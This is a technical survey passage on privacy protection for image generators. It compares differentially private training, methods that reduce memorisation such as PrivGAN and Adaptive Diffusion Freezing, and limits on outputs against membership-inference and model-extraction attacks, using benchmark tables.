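| DPDM | 3.8 | 206.4 | 110.1 | 36.1 | 4.4 | 111.9 | 29.2 |
| DP-FETA | 3.8 | 139.8 | 95.3 | 13.7 | 3.4 | 52.8 | 27.8 |
| FETA-Pro | 3.8 | 120.4 | 69.0 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 31.0 | 20.3 |

MNIST is far easier than CIFAR-10 to learn with differential privacy. A model can learn the shape of a handwritten seven from what thousands of images share, and the noise added in training hides little of that. Photographs of dogs have much less in common. The undefended CIFAR-10 model attacked with SecMI reached an FID of about 10, but its design was different, so comparing its FID with a privately trained model's gives only a rough estimate of the image quality lost to privacy.

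Gong and colleagues also trained FETA-Pro without the noise on four datasets, though not on CIFAR-10, which gives a better measure of how much the noise reduces image quality. On MNIST, the FID without noise was 1.1, and the noise added 1.4 at ε = 10 and 6.9 at ε = 1. On Camelyon, the FID without noise was 6.6, and the noise added 13.7 and 24.4. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, it was 7.0, and the noise added 13.0 and 41.0.

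Classifiers trained on the synthetic images lost much less accuracy than one would expect from the images' FID. On Camelyon, a tumour classifier trained on FETA-Pro images made at ε = 1 classified 84.0% of real patches correctly, compared with 87.7% for one trained on real patches. A hospital that only wants to share training data for such a classifier may find that loss acceptable. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a classifier trained on images from the same method was only 37.9% accurate, where guessing would give 10%.

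Differential privacy also reduces the variety of the images. In the benchmark, DPDM's images for CIFAR-10 at ε = 10 had a precision of 0.59 but a recall of 0.04, which means they were plausible enough but covered almost none of the real collection's range. On Camelyon, recall was 0.29. Some loss is unavoidable because the method limits how much any single image can influence the model, so the model learns little from a handful of images of a rare tumour. More data helps only if it includes more of the rare cases.

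All these figures are for images 32 pixels wide or smaller, and the researchers shrank the faces and tissue patches to that size. When Gong and colleagues trained DPDM on larger faces at ε = 10, the FID rose from 28.8 at 32 pixels to 106.7 at 64 and 210.8 at 128. They kept the models small, so a larger model might do better, but these tests give no evidence that a hospital could produce full-size scans this way.

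The published ε also somewhat understates the privacy loss. Developers choose the settings that work best on the private data, and that choice reveals something about the data. The benchmark reports that private image methods generally leave this leakage out of ε, and its own ε values omit it too. The settings matter a good deal for FETA-Pro, whose FID on MNIST ranged from 8.0 to 31.1 depending on how the same privacy budget was divided.

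### How a warm-up lowers the cost

DP-FETA and FETA-Pro improve on DPDM by training the model on something simple before DP-SGD begins. *From Easy to Hard* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DP-FETA, which starts with "central images". To make each one, the developer draws a random sample of private images, limits the length of each image's vector of pixel values, averages the images and adds noise. One image can change an average of B images by at most 1/B of the permitted length, so a little noise is enough to hide it. The result is a blur with rough outlines and colours. The developer makes a few dozen to a few hundred central images, trains the diffusion model on them and then continues with DP-SGD on the private images.

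Creating the central images uses some of the privacy budget once. Because of post-processing, the developer can then train on them for as many steps as needed without using more. DP-SGD uses some of the budget every time it returns to the private images, and it adds noise to millions of gradient entries. By the time DP-SGD starts, the model has already learned the basic colours and shapes, so the remaining budget can go towards detail.

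Averages are informative only when the images resemble each other. FETA-Pro therefore adds a second summary, made of random Fourier features, which capture more of the texture. For an image h, written as a vector of pixels, each pair of features is

√(2/K) · cos(ωⱼ · h) and √(2/K) · sin(ωⱼ · h)

where ωⱼ is a random vector and K is 10,000. The features of one image always form a vector of length 1, so one image among N changes the average by at most 1/N. Gong and colleagues add noise to this average and then train a small GAN-type generator, without a discriminator, until the average features of its images match. The images from this helper serve as a second round of warm-up for the diffusion model.

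On Camelyon at ε = 1, the FID was 111.9 with no warm-up, 52.8 with central images, 45.2 with the Fourier features and 31.0 with both. Using the Fourier features first and the central images second gave 37.7, which supports going from simple to complex. The warm-up can take too much of the privacy budget. When the researchers spent heavily on it, DP-SGD had to use more noise, which lowered accuracy on MNIST from 97.3% to 93.5%.

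Under a very strict privacy budget, methods that don't use DP-SGD can work better. At ε = 0.2 on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes, the two best methods in the benchmark were DP-Kernel and DP-MERF, which add noise to low-dimensional quantities (the training loss and the average features). Classifiers trained on their images reached about 71% accuracy. At ε = 10, both methods fell well behind the diffusion methods.

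### Starting from public images

A developer can also pretrain the generator on public pictures, which uses none of the privacy budget, and use the private images only for fine-tuning. The next table shows the accuracy of classifiers trained on the synthetic images and tested on real ones. The FETA-Pro row comes from Gong and colleagues, who followed the benchmark's procedure, and the other rows come from the benchmark. The public pictures were from ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

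| Method | Use of public images | CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 10 | Camelyon, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPDM | None | 28.9% | 36.8% | 80.6% |
| FETA-Pro | None | 37.9% | 47.0% | 84.0% |
| PDP-Diffusion | Pretraining on all of ImageNet | 59.3% | 70.1% | 85.2% |
| DP-LoRA | Pretraining, then low-rank fine-tuning | 64.6% | 77.2% | 84.1% |
| Private Evolution | Ready-made model, no private training | 64.6% | 75.3% | 63.3% |
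| PrivImage | Pretraining on a matching 5% of ImageNet | 74.5% | 78.4% | 82.8% |

Some published figures are slightly higher. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, the benchmark also lists 30.8% for DPDM and 75.0% for PrivImage, but these use the version of the classifier that did best on the private test images, as many earlier papers did. Gong and colleagues point out that selecting a classifier this way inflates the score and breaks the privacy guarantee, because the choice depends on private images. They instead choose the classifier using a separate set of private images and add noise to the count of correct answers, which lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on average at ε = 1.

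**PrivImage** selects public images that resemble the private ones. The developer trains a classifier on ImageNet, uses it to count how many private images fall into each category, and adds noise to the counts. The ImageNet images in the 50 categories with the highest noisy counts, out of 1,000, become the pretraining set. Choosing similar images matters more than using many images. At ε = 10, pretraining the same diffusion model on the matching 5% of ImageNet led to an accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 70.1% for all of ImageNet and 53.8% for a random 5%. Adding a random 5% to the matching 5% lowered accuracy to 73.7%.

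**DP-LoRA** freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and trains only a low-rank correction BA, the product of two thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. DP-SGD therefore adds noise to fewer entries, which reduces the overall magnitude of the noise. DP-LoRA was the best method in the benchmark on satellite pictures at ε = 1, with an accuracy of 70.7% against 47.3% for PrivImage. Its FID can be misleading. On MNIST at ε = 10, the FID was 95.4 although classifiers reached 97.1% accuracy, and it fell to 12.1 when the researchers enlarged the digits from 28 to 32 pixels.

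Another option is RAPID, a retrieval method unrelated to the decoder fine-tuning method of the same name described earlier. It stores the intermediate denoising results of public images. During private training, the developer looks up stored results that resemble those of a private image and uses them in place of the early, noisy part of the denoising process. The developer then has to train only the later part, which adds detail, on the private images with DP-SGD.

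**Private Evolution** involves no training on the private images. It starts from a batch of images made by an existing generator, and each round has three steps:

1. Each private image votes for the generated image closest to it.
2. The developer adds noise to the vote counts.
3. The generator makes variations on the images with the most votes, and these form the next batch.

Each private image adds one vote per round, and the benchmark used only eight rounds, so moderate noise hides the image's contribution. The method works with a commercial generator whose weights the hospital can't see. It produces a set of synthetic images rather than a new model, so it is closer to an output-side defence than to the other methods here.

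The method can only select, by voting, from images that an existing generator makes, so its results depend on what that generator can produce. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 10 it had an FID of 9.2, the best in the benchmark, but its generator had about 270 million weights, roughly 70 times as many as the others. On Camelyon its precision was 0.01, so almost none of its images looked like real tissue.

### Are public images a fair starting point?

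The case for pretraining assumes that using the public images harms nobody and that they resemble the private ones, but both assumptions are disputable.

The ε of a pretrained generator covers only the private images and doesn't limit what the model reveals about the public ones. If a hospital fine-tunes Stable Diffusion with DP-SGD, for example, the guarantee protects its patients but not the people in LAION, the web collection used to train the original model. Gong and colleagues cite a warning by Tramèr and co-authors that public datasets can also compromise privacy, and give the example of GPT-2, a language model that memorised a man's phone number from a public web page. Being able to download a picture doesn't mean that the person in it agreed to its use. The benchmark's designers accepted ImageNet as public but excluded LAION because of privacy and copyright concerns.

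CIFAR-10 is a favourable test because its ten classes are animals and vehicles, which are also common in ImageNet. A dataset whose contents are already public at higher resolution hardly needs protection, so the rise from 28.9% to 74.5% is weak evidence about results on data that people want to keep private. On Camelyon at ε = 1, PrivImage was less accurate than FETA-Pro, which used no public images. On MNIST, FETA-Pro reached 97.3% and PDP-Diffusion 94.5%.

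Despite the objection, public images can still help with medical data. At ε = 1 on Camelyon, PDP-Diffusion had an FID of 15.0 against 31.0 for FETA-Pro, and its classifiers were slightly more accurate. Photographs of dogs apparently teach a model something about edges and textures that carries over to tissue. But the benefit is much smaller than CIFAR-10 results suggest, so a developer should measure it on data like their own. Combining the two approaches doesn't always help, since adding FETA-Pro's warm-up to PDP-Diffusion raised the Camelyon FID from 15.0 to 17.2.

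### Computing time and failed runs

Ordinary training needs only the average gradient of a batch, but DP-SGD clips each image's gradient, so it needs them individually. At four bytes per number, 4,096 gradients take up 62 gigabytes for a model with 3.8 million weights, and almost 1,900 gigabytes for the model with 114 million weights that was attacked with GSA. A developer can save memory by processing the batch in portions, but this takes longer.

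Gong and colleagues measured the cost on CIFAR-10 with four professional graphics cards:

| Method | Preparation | Private training | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-MERF | None | About 1 minute | 18.6 GB |
| DP-GAN | None | 3.3 hours | 46.1 GB |
| DPDM | None | 20.5 hours | 96.3 GB |
| PrivImage | 32 hours | 20.5 hours | 96.3 GB |
| DP-LoRA | 75 hours | 20.5 hours | 40.0 GB |
| Private Evolution | None | None; 12 hours to produce the images | 183.0 GB |

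FETA-Pro's warm-up adds only six minutes to DPDM's training time. The table has no undefended model, so it doesn't show how much of the total time is due to privacy. Twenty hours is a long time to train a tiny model on 45,000 small photographs. Generation is no slower than usual, since the noise affects only training. DPDM made 60,000 images in about ten minutes.

Training can also fail, and GANs are the most vulnerable because they depend on a balance between two networks. DP-GAN applies DP-SGD only to the discriminator. This is enough for the privacy guarantee because the generator never receives the private images, but the clipping and noise weaken the discriminator relative to the generator. GS-WGAN instead adds noise to the gradients that pass from the discriminator to the generator. This leaves the discriminator unprotected, so the developer must never release it.

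The results for DP-GAN and GS-WGAN are erratic. On 32-pixel faces at ε = 10, DP-GAN nearly matched DPDM, with an FID of 31.7 against 28.8, but at 64 pixels its FID rose to 395.0 while DPDM's rose to 106.7. On Camelyon, classifiers trained on DP-GAN's images did worse at ε = 10 than at ε = 1, although the looser budget requires less noise. GS-WGAN's faces at ε = 1 had an Inception Score of 1.00, the lowest possible value, so the Inception network classified all of them the same way, which is consistent with complete mode collapse.

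Diffusion models train more steadily under noise, although this wasn't clear at first. In 2023, Carlini and co-authors reported that DP-SGD made their diffusion models diverge on CIFAR-10. DPDM and its successors do complete training on CIFAR-10, so the 2023 result is best read as an early attempt. Poor image quality is now a bigger problem than failed training runs.

If a training run fails and the developer looks at the result, changes the settings and starts again on the same private images, the failed run has still used up some privacy and must be counted in the total ε. A method that often needs restarting is therefore less private than its published ε implies.

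### What differential privacy does not protect

Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about any one training image. By design, it still lets the model learn what many images have in common, and sometimes that shared information is what needs protecting. If an artist has 30 pictures in the training set and each is protected at ε = 1, the guarantee for the 30 together weakens to about ε = 30, so a test that pools evidence from all of them may well succeed.

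Private training doesn't stop model extraction either. A customer who collects 50,000 generated images can still train a copy on them, because they reflect the overall distribution that private training tries to preserve. But differential privacy survives post-processing, so a copy made only from the model's outputs reveals no more about any private image than the original does. The patients therefore remain protected even if the hospital loses control of its generator.

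Differential privacy does not guarantee protection against evasion. It limits how much any one training image can influence the model, but it does not limit how much the finished model's output can change when someone alters its input. An editing service could train its encoder with ε = 1 and still return the wrong picture for a slightly doctored photograph.

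## Training methods that reduce memorisation without a guarantee

Because differential privacy lowers image quality so much, researchers have looked for less damaging ways to stop a generator from memorising its training images. These methods change the data, the loss or the architecture, usually without adding noise to the gradients. None of them has a useful proven limit on what the model reveals. The evidence for them is that attacks have failed, which a new attack could overturn.

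### Early attempts on GANs

*LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2019) was the first study of membership inference against generative models. It used GANs trained on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of 13,233 photographs. The white-box attack, which ranks candidate photographs by discriminator score and labels the highest-scoring ones as training members, was almost always right when no defence was used.

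They then tried two standard remedies for overfitting. Weight normalisation splits each weight vector into a length and a direction, which the developer trains separately. Dropout disables random connections during training, and here it disabled half of those in every layer of the discriminator. The table shows by how many percentage points the attack beat guessing, for GANs trained on the 10 or the 500 people with the most photographs.

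| Defence | 10 people | 500 people | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 52 | Baseline |
| Weight normalisation | 88 | 46 | Often unstable |
| Dropout | 70 | 23 | Many more epochs needed |

The undefended attack was about as accurate on 500 people as on 10. Members made up a larger share of the candidates, so guessing was more accurate and the attack had less room to improve on it. Weight normalisation barely reduced the leak, and it often let one of the GAN's two networks dominate the other. Dropout helped more, but the GAN took longer to produce plausible faces. Hayes and colleagues judged the faces by eye, so there is no FID measurement of the loss in quality.

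These results are also harder to interpret because members and non-members were different people. The discriminator could score a photograph highly because it had learned the person's face, even if it hadn't memorised the photograph. This may explain part of the attack's success that remained after dropout. The LAION and COCO test of Stable Diffusion had a similar flaw.

Another GAN design, BEGAN, produced good CIFAR-10 images with no added defence, and the attack beat guessing by only 9 points. The choice of model can therefore matter more than a defence added afterwards.

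### Training a GAN against a built-in attacker

Mukherjee, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *PrivGAN*, made an attacker part of the training. The developer splits the images at random into N equal parts and trains a separate generator and discriminator on each. An additional network, the privacy discriminator, receives a generated image and guesses which generator made it. A generator that has memorised its own part of the data is easy to identify, so each generator must learn to make images that could have come from any of them. The combined loss is

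Σᵢ [V(Gᵢ, Dᵢ) + λ · E log Dₚⁱ(Gᵢ(z))]

where V is the ordinary GAN loss for pair i, z is a random latent code, and Dₚⁱ is the probability that the privacy discriminator assigns to the correct generator. The generators minimise this sum and the discriminators maximise it. The weight λ sets how much privacy counts.

Mukherjee and colleagues prove that this amounts to matching each generator to its own part of the data while limiting how much the generators can differ. With unlimited data, all the parts would have the same distribution, so the limit would not keep any generator from matching its part. In a real dataset the parts differ by chance, and the limit makes the generators less likely to learn those differences.

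The extra network makes training harder to start. Mukherjee and colleagues first trained the privacy discriminator for 50 epochs to tell the parts of the real data apart. They then kept it fixed for 100 epochs while the generators learned to make images, because the combined loss otherwise swung widely at first.

The generators were trained on a tenth of each dataset and tested with the attack from *LOGAN*. The table shows, for two generators, what share of the images flagged by the attack were from the training set. Random guessing would give 10%.

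| Dataset | Undefended GAN | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.7% | 14.4% | 12.0% | 9.6% |
| FashionMNIST | 52.7% | 19.2% | 19.2% | 9.5% |
| LFW | 72.4% | 14.8% | 10.7% | 8.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.3% | 56.8% | 42.4% | 15.4% |

CIFAR-10 needed either a large λ or more generators. At λ = 1, going from two generators to four reduced the figure from 42.4% to 13.9%.

Another of their measurements shows that an attack doing no better than guessing is weak evidence of safety. They calculated the total variation distance between the discriminator scores of members and non-members, which limits how well any attack using only those scores can do. On LFW at λ = 10, where the usual attack did slightly worse than guessing, the distance was 0.26. With equal numbers of members and non-members, an attacker who knew both score distributions could therefore be right 63% of the time.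 At λ = 1 the distance was only 0.10, so the stronger setting may have leaked more. Sampling error inflates these distances, but in the same test the distance was only about 0.04 for GANs trained with differential privacy.

PrivGAN's images get worse as λ rises, with some classes appearing too often and others too rarely. The study reports no FID. Classifiers trained on the images lost almost no accuracy on MNIST and FashionMNIST at λ = 0.1 or 1, but the same settings left CIFAR-10 exposed. The developer also has to train N generators and N discriminators, and should never release the privacy discriminator, since it could help an attacker.

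Ha, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Privacy-preserving GAN*, object that splitting the data gives each discriminator fewer images to learn, which makes memorisation easier. Their MP-GAN uses one generator and one discriminator. The developer trains them on about 90% of the images and keeps the rest as a reference set. A membership network uses the activations of one of the discriminator's hidden layers to predict whether an image came from the training set or the reference set. It also learns to label generated images as members of the training set. Training adjusts the generator and discriminator to make these predictions wrong, but uses the reference images to adjust only the membership network.

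Ha and colleagues tested this on 200 training images and 20 reference images, a size at which GANs memorise easily. With a strong privacy term, three attacks did about as well as guessing. On MNIST, when each model's images were most useful for training a classifier, an attack on the discriminator was over 70% accurate (guessing would give 50%) against every competing model, including PrivGAN and two GANs with differential privacy. Stopping those models' training early enough to keep the attack near 60% accuracy left classifiers trained on their images less than 40% accurate.

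MP-GAN's drawback is that it fails to learn some features of the training images. When Ha and colleagues searched for the generated face closest to each training face, the results had the right face shape and gender but lacked glasses, wrinkles and bandanas. In another test, they added a small white square to every training image but to none of the reference images, and the square hardly ever appeared in the output. Because every training image had the square, this test shows that MP-GAN suppresses whatever separates the training set from the reference set. Ha and colleagues instead conclude that it ignores the peculiarities of individual images. With 20 reference scans, MP-GAN could suppress a common kind of tumour that happens to be missing from them.

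### Changes to diffusion training

A diffusion model has no discriminator to attack or regularise, so the methods below change other parts of its training.

**Weight decay** changes the update. The developer adds a multiple of the weights to the gradient, so in its simplest form the step becomes

θ ← θ − η(∇L + wθ)

where η is the learning rate and w sets the strength. Each step pulls the weights slightly towards zero, which makes it harder for the network to keep a detail that only one image calls for.

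**Cutout** blanks out a square at a random position in each image, so the model rarely trains on exactly the same picture twice. The method comes from classifiers, where it does little harm because an object's label is still correct when a patch is missing. A generator, however, learns to reproduce its training pictures, so it can learn to reproduce the blank squares too. Random mirroring avoids this problem for most photographs, and the SecMI attack works much better against models trained without it. Mirroring doesn't suit every dataset, since a mirrored chest scan has the heart on the wrong side.

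**Privacy distillation** replaces the whole training set with synthetic images. The developer trains a teacher model on the real images, uses it to generate synthetic ones and discards any that are too close to a real image. The developer then trains a student model only on the remaining synthetic images and releases the student. The student never processes a real image, but it can still learn anything that the teacher memorised and the filter did not remove.

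In **disjoint training**, each model learns from different images. *Dual-Model Defense* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) splits the training set in half, trains a diffusion model on each half, and offers two ways to use the pair.

In DualMD, the server alternates between the two models during generation, so neither removes all the noise from an image. Each denoising step still runs only one network, but the server has to store both. DualMD protects only against black-box attackers, because anyone who obtains the weights can attack each model separately. Each model has also trained on only half the data, which makes memorisation more likely.

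DistillMD trains a third model and releases only that one. The student's target is a teacher's prediction of the noise instead of the noise itself, and the loss is

‖ε_teacher(xₜ, t) − ε_student(xₜ, t)‖²

For an image from the first half, the teacher is the model trained on the second half, and vice versa. The student therefore learns to make the errors that a model makes on unfamiliar images, which removes the difference that SecMI relies on. Unlike MP-GAN, this method doesn't require setting images aside, but the developer has to train three models. It also assumes that each half is new to the model trained on the other half. This isn't true if a patient has scans in both halves, so a hospital should split the data by patient.

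Tran and colleagues found that DistillMD preserved quality better in models without prompts, while DualMD preserved it better in text-to-image models. Neither was enough against attacks that used the training captions. Text-to-image models also overfit to their captions, so varying the captions during training was crucial.

**SMP-LoRA** (Luo et al., 2025) fine-tunes a pretrained latent diffusion model by training a low-rank correction to the weights, as DP-LoRA does, but adds an adversarial privacy term to the loss instead of noise to the gradients. Guo, Han and Wu (2026) point out in *Adaptive Diffusion Freezing* that this protects only the images used for fine-tuning and leaves the original training set exposed. This matters less for a hospital that fine-tunes a public model on its scans, because the fine-tuning images are the sensitive ones and usually leak more. They also note that adversarial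 training is often considerably more complicated.

**Higher-order Langevin dynamics** changes how noise enters the image. In *Defending Diffusion Models Against Membership Inference Attacks via Higher-Order Langevin Dynamics*, Sterling, El-Laham and Bugallo (2025) attach extra variables to every pixel, comparable to its velocity and acceleration. Random noise enters only the last of these variables and reaches the pixel through the others. The network learns to undo the noise in the last variable. An attacker who has an image doesn't know the random starting values of the extra variables, so can't exactly repeat the calculation that tests such as SecMI rely on. If there are n variables per pixel, including the pixel itself, and the extra ones start with variance v, the attacker's expected squared error is v(n − 1).

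Sterling and colleagues also prove a differential privacy limit, but it covers only one noisy copy of an image. Training uses many copies, and its loss also uses the noise values, which is the same gap that undermined DP-Promise. They concede that the limit is strict only if the developer adds a lot of noise to the image at the start.

The experiments are also limited. On the full CIFAR-10 collection, the attack had an AUC of 0.503 against an ordinary diffusion model with an FID of 7.03, so there was no leak to reduce. The comparison therefore used models trained on 128 images, where the method gave a better combination of AUC and FID than training with clipped and noisy gradients. Those FIDs were calculated from 128 held-out images, far too few for a reliable value. The only attack tested was a successor to SecMI, so the results don't show how well the method works against an attacker who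 uses gradients.

### Adaptive Diffusion Freezing step by step

Guo and colleagues start from the observation that a diffusion model may overfit an image badly at some timesteps and hardly at all at others. Weight decay acts on all timesteps alike. Skipping the risky timesteps would leave the model unable to denoise at those noise levels. Adaptive Diffusion Freezing therefore excludes some of the images at each timestep and trains on the rest:

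1. Split the training images into K equal subsets. The standard setting is K = 10.
2. Train normally for five epochs. For each subset k and timestep t, record how far the average loss fell between the first and the fifth epoch, Δℓ = ℓ⁽¹⁾ − ℓ⁽⁵⁾. A large fall means that the model fits those images quickly at that timestep, which Guo and colleagues treat as a sign of memorisation.
3. Build a mask, a table of zeros and ones with a row for every subset and a column for every timestep. A sigmoid function turns Δℓ into a probability of freezing, and a random draw decides each entry. The draw must freeze the same share s of subsets at every timestep. With s = 0.3, three subsets out of ten sit out.
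4. Carry out the main training. For each image in the batch, draw a timestep and look up the mask. If the entry is zero, leave the image out of the loss.

Training might skip subset 4 at timestep 100 and use it again at timestep 101. The mask stays fixed throughout step 4, because removing an image later doesn't undo its influence on the weights. For the same reason, the developer should discard the weights from step 2 and start the main training from scratch.

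The share s controls the strength of the defence. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 steadily weakened the attacks and hardly affected the FID, but at 0.9 the FID rose sharply. A variant with separate networks for different ranges of timesteps leaked less but takes more training time and storage. With five networks, its FID was 18.0 instead of 17.4.

The risk estimate in steps 2 and 3 may contribute little. Guo and colleagues checked it on individual training images and found that the loss had fallen by an average of 0.972 for members that an attack identified and 0.966 for those it missed. The difference is statistically significant but tiny. If two subsets differed by that much, the sigmoid would give them freezing probabilities of 0.726 and 0.724. Averaging over 2,500 images should make random subsets differ even less, so the mask is probably close to random.

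Guo and colleagues compared their mask with a random one that left out the same share of timesteps for each image. The risk-based mask gave a lower GSA AUC at almost the same FID. Several training runs of each would show whether that difference is real. Part of the benefit of masking surely comes from less exposure, since each image contributes to 30% fewer updates and leakage grows with the length of training. Hayes and colleagues had already suggested stopping a GAN's training once the images look good but before the attack becomes accurate. An undefended diffusion model stopped 30% earlier would be a useful comparison and would take almost no extra work.

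### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Guo and colleagues trained a diffusion model with 36 million weights on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, held out another 25,000 and compared five defences. They timed the defences in separate runs of 10,000 steps.

| Defence | FID | GSA AUC | GSA TPR at 1% FPR | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 0.858 | 23.9% | 1.00 |
| Cutout | 29.1 | 0.635 | 2.1% | 1.01 |
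| Weight decay | 27.2 | 0.559 | 1.4% | 1.01 |
| DP-SGD, ε not stated | 22.1 | 0.745 | 9.1% | 2.54 |
| Privacy distillation | 55.2 | 0.548 | 1.3% | 4.43 |
| Adaptive Diffusion Freezing | 17.7 | 0.622 | 3.4% | 2.41 |

Freezing is the only defence here that didn't worsen the FID, but weight decay protects members better. At a threshold that wrongly flags 250 of the 25,000 non-members, GSA would correctly flag 5,975 members with no defence, 850 with freezing and 350 with weight decay, compared with 250 by guessing. A hospital that values patient privacy over image quality might reasonably choose weight decay, which adds almost no training time.

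The settings behind the table also favour freezing somewhat. Guo and colleagues say they set the strength of each adjustable defence so that its FID was close to the undefended model's. Weight decay's FID was 27.2, compared with 18.2 for the undefended model, so a milder setting would have made a fairer comparison. But when they varied the strength elsewhere, freezing had the better combination of FID and leakage across the range.

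Results on the other datasets were similar. On satellite pictures, freezing reduced the GSA AUC from 0.709 to 0.534 and the FID from 23.5 to 22.2, while weight decay reached an AUC of 0.540 with an FID of 38.8. On the STL-10 photographs, weight decay was again more private than freezing, with an AUC of 0.532 against 0.636, but its FID was 31.2 against 20.1.

Cutout's protection depends on the attack. On the satellite pictures it lowered the GSA AUC from 0.709 to 0.576 but left the SecMI AUC at 0.62. On CIFAR-10 it gave the second-worst FID in the table, probably because Cutout leaves holes in the training images.

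**DP-SGD seems to do little damage to image quality because it was run with little noise.** Guo and colleagues chose the noise to preserve the FID and give no ε. GSA had a TPR of 2.9% at a 0.1% FPR, which is possible only if ε is above about 3. It is probably far higher, because the small diffusion models trained from scratch at ε = 10 had FIDs of 69 or more on CIFAR-10. The row therefore shows the effect of clipping and a little noise, and can't be used to estimate how much a meaningful guarantee would reduce image quality. SecMI had almost the same AUC against this DP-SGD model (0.563) as against the frozen one (0.553), and only GSA revealed the difference in privacy.

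The relative times would change in a longer training run. Freezing added about 2,400 seconds to a 1,700-second run. If nearly all of that went into the risk estimate, which the developer makes once, freezing would add only about 14% to a run ten times as long. DP-SGD's relative overhead wouldn't shrink, because it has to process each image's gradient separately at every step.

Distillation took 7,458 seconds. Training the teacher and the student took less than half of that, and most of the rest presumably went into generating 2,000 synthetic images. At that rate, generating replacements for all 25,000 training images would take about 14 hours. If the student in the quality test was also trained on only 2,000 images, that would help explain its FID of 55.2, and a larger synthetic set might do better.

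### An inconsistency in the freezing results

Guo and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with different random splits into subsets to check that the result didn't depend on one lucky split. The two sets of figures don't match.

| Measure | Main comparison | Range over different splits |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 17.67 | 16.96 to 17.40 |
| SecMI AUC, statistical version | 0.553 | 0.611 to 0.617 |
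| SecMI AUC, neural-network version | 0.524 | 0.595 to 0.608 |
| GSA AUC | 0.622 | 0.622 to 0.644 |

The statistical SecMI result is about 30 standard deviations from the average over the splits, so the choice of split can't explain it. The main comparison may have used a stronger setting, such as a larger frozen share or several networks, which would also fit its higher FID. But a stronger setting should have clearly lowered the GSA AUC too, and that figure is at the edge of the range. Guo and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, so a different setting is only a guess.

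The discrepancy affects how much protection a developer should expect. The undefended model had a SecMI AUC of 0.737. A fall to 0.553 removes 78% of the attack's advantage over random guessing (an AUC of 0.5), while a fall to 0.614, the average over the splits, removes 52%. Until someone reproduces the lower value, the higher one is the safer estimate. Freezing reduced leakage in either case, and an attack tailored to the mask regained only part of the lost advantage.

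### Stable Diffusion 3

Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3, a large text-to-image model, on photographs from COCO. Freezing lowered the FID from 31.2 to 26.5 and the GSA AUC from 0.682 to 0.653. SecMI was already close to chance against the undefended version, with an AUC of 0.519, so its fall to 0.516 is not meaningful evidence of protection.

The drop in the GSA AUC is small. On CIFAR-10, changing the split alone moved that measure by as much as 0.022. The gain in FID looks more substantial. As with SMP-LoRA, the test covers only the fine-tuning images. It doesn't show that freezing could protect the much larger collection used to train the original model, and a developer who downloads a finished model can't change that training.

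### When protection and quality improve together

A defence can narrow the gap between a model's loss on training images and its loss on new ones by lowering the loss on new images or raising the loss on training images. If the loss on new images falls, the model has learned more about images in general, and its output should improve. If only the loss on training images rises, the model gives less information to both attackers and customers.

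Both can improve only while the undefended model is overfitting. The CIFAR-10 model's GSA AUC of 0.858 suggests that it was overfitting, and moderate freezing lowered its FID from 18.2 to about 17.2, averaged over the splits. The fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 also had room to improve. The gain ends once the overfitting is gone. At s = 0.9, the model trains on only one subset in ten at any given timestep, which gives it too few examples to learn to denoise well.

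Rare images are harder to protect, because even a model that overfits most of its data may need everything it learns from a few pictures. If only one patient in the training set has a certain tumour, the generator can reproduce that tumour only by learning it from that patient's scans. It will then fit those scans better than comparable new ones, which is what a membership test detects. If the generator doesn't learn the tumour, its images will lack it, a more serious loss than the glasses and bandanas missing from MP-GAN's images. Losing one rare tumour would hardly change the FID.

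A developer can find the point where protection starts to reduce image quality by strengthening the defence in stages and tracking the denoising loss on held-out images. While that loss keeps falling, more protection probably doesn't reduce quality. Once it starts to rise, the defence is removing something the model could have used on new images.

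## Degrading, filtering and rationing the images a model returns

A company can protect a finished model by changing, withholding or rationing the images it returns. These defences need no retraining, and the company can adjust or drop them at any time. But attackers and honest customers receive the same images, so a change that makes them less useful to attackers often makes them worse for customers too. Most of the evidence comes from GANs, and the tests on diffusion models are few and small.

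### How many images a copy needs

Hu and Pang's extraction attack needs only images the target model has generated. The attacker requests them with random latent codes, or downloads ones the owner has already released, and trains a new GAN on them. Hu and Pang kept the version of each copied model with the best extraction accuracy, because an attacker can't measure extraction fidelity without the target's training set.

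The table shows the extraction fidelity of copies of a Progressive GAN trained on CelebA faces. The target's own FID is 3.40.

| Images collected | Progressive GAN copy | SNGAN copy |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 4.93 | 9.29 |
| 70,000 | 4.65 | 8.38 |
| 90,000 | 4.44 | 7.38 |

Going from 50,000 to 90,000 images closes only about a third of the better copy's gap to the target, so a company gains little by lowering its limit from 90,000 to 50,000. A useful limit has to be much lower. With 10,000 images, the SNGAN copy scored above 10 on both extraction measures, and Hu and Pang consider small releases relatively safe. A 10,000-image limit doesn't affect image quality, but it shuts out honest customers who need more, and an attacker with five accounts can still get 50,000 images.

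An attacker who has real training images can also use them to make up for a limit on how many images the model returns. Adding about 20,000 real images to 50,000 generated faces improved the copy of Progressive GAN more than adding 20,000 extra generated faces did (4.54 against 4.65, where lower is better).

Buying images from a model is cheap. *Stealing Machine Learning Models* (2021), the published version of Hu and Pang's study, estimates that 90,000 queries would cost $133.50. The estimate uses Google's price for analysing images, and generating them may cost more, but even at a hypothetical four cents each, 50,000 images would cost only $2,000. (The published version swaps the names "accuracy" and "fidelity", so the same term has different definitions in the two versions.)

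A copy can also be a starting point for training a model to make other kinds of picture. Hu and Pang copied a StyleGAN trained on three million bedroom photographs, using 50,000 images it had generated, and then continued training the copy on 168,000 photographs of classrooms. The resulting model had an FID of 16.47, compared with 20.34 for the same GAN trained on the classrooms from scratch. They did not try pretraining on real bedroom photographs, which are public and might have helped as much.

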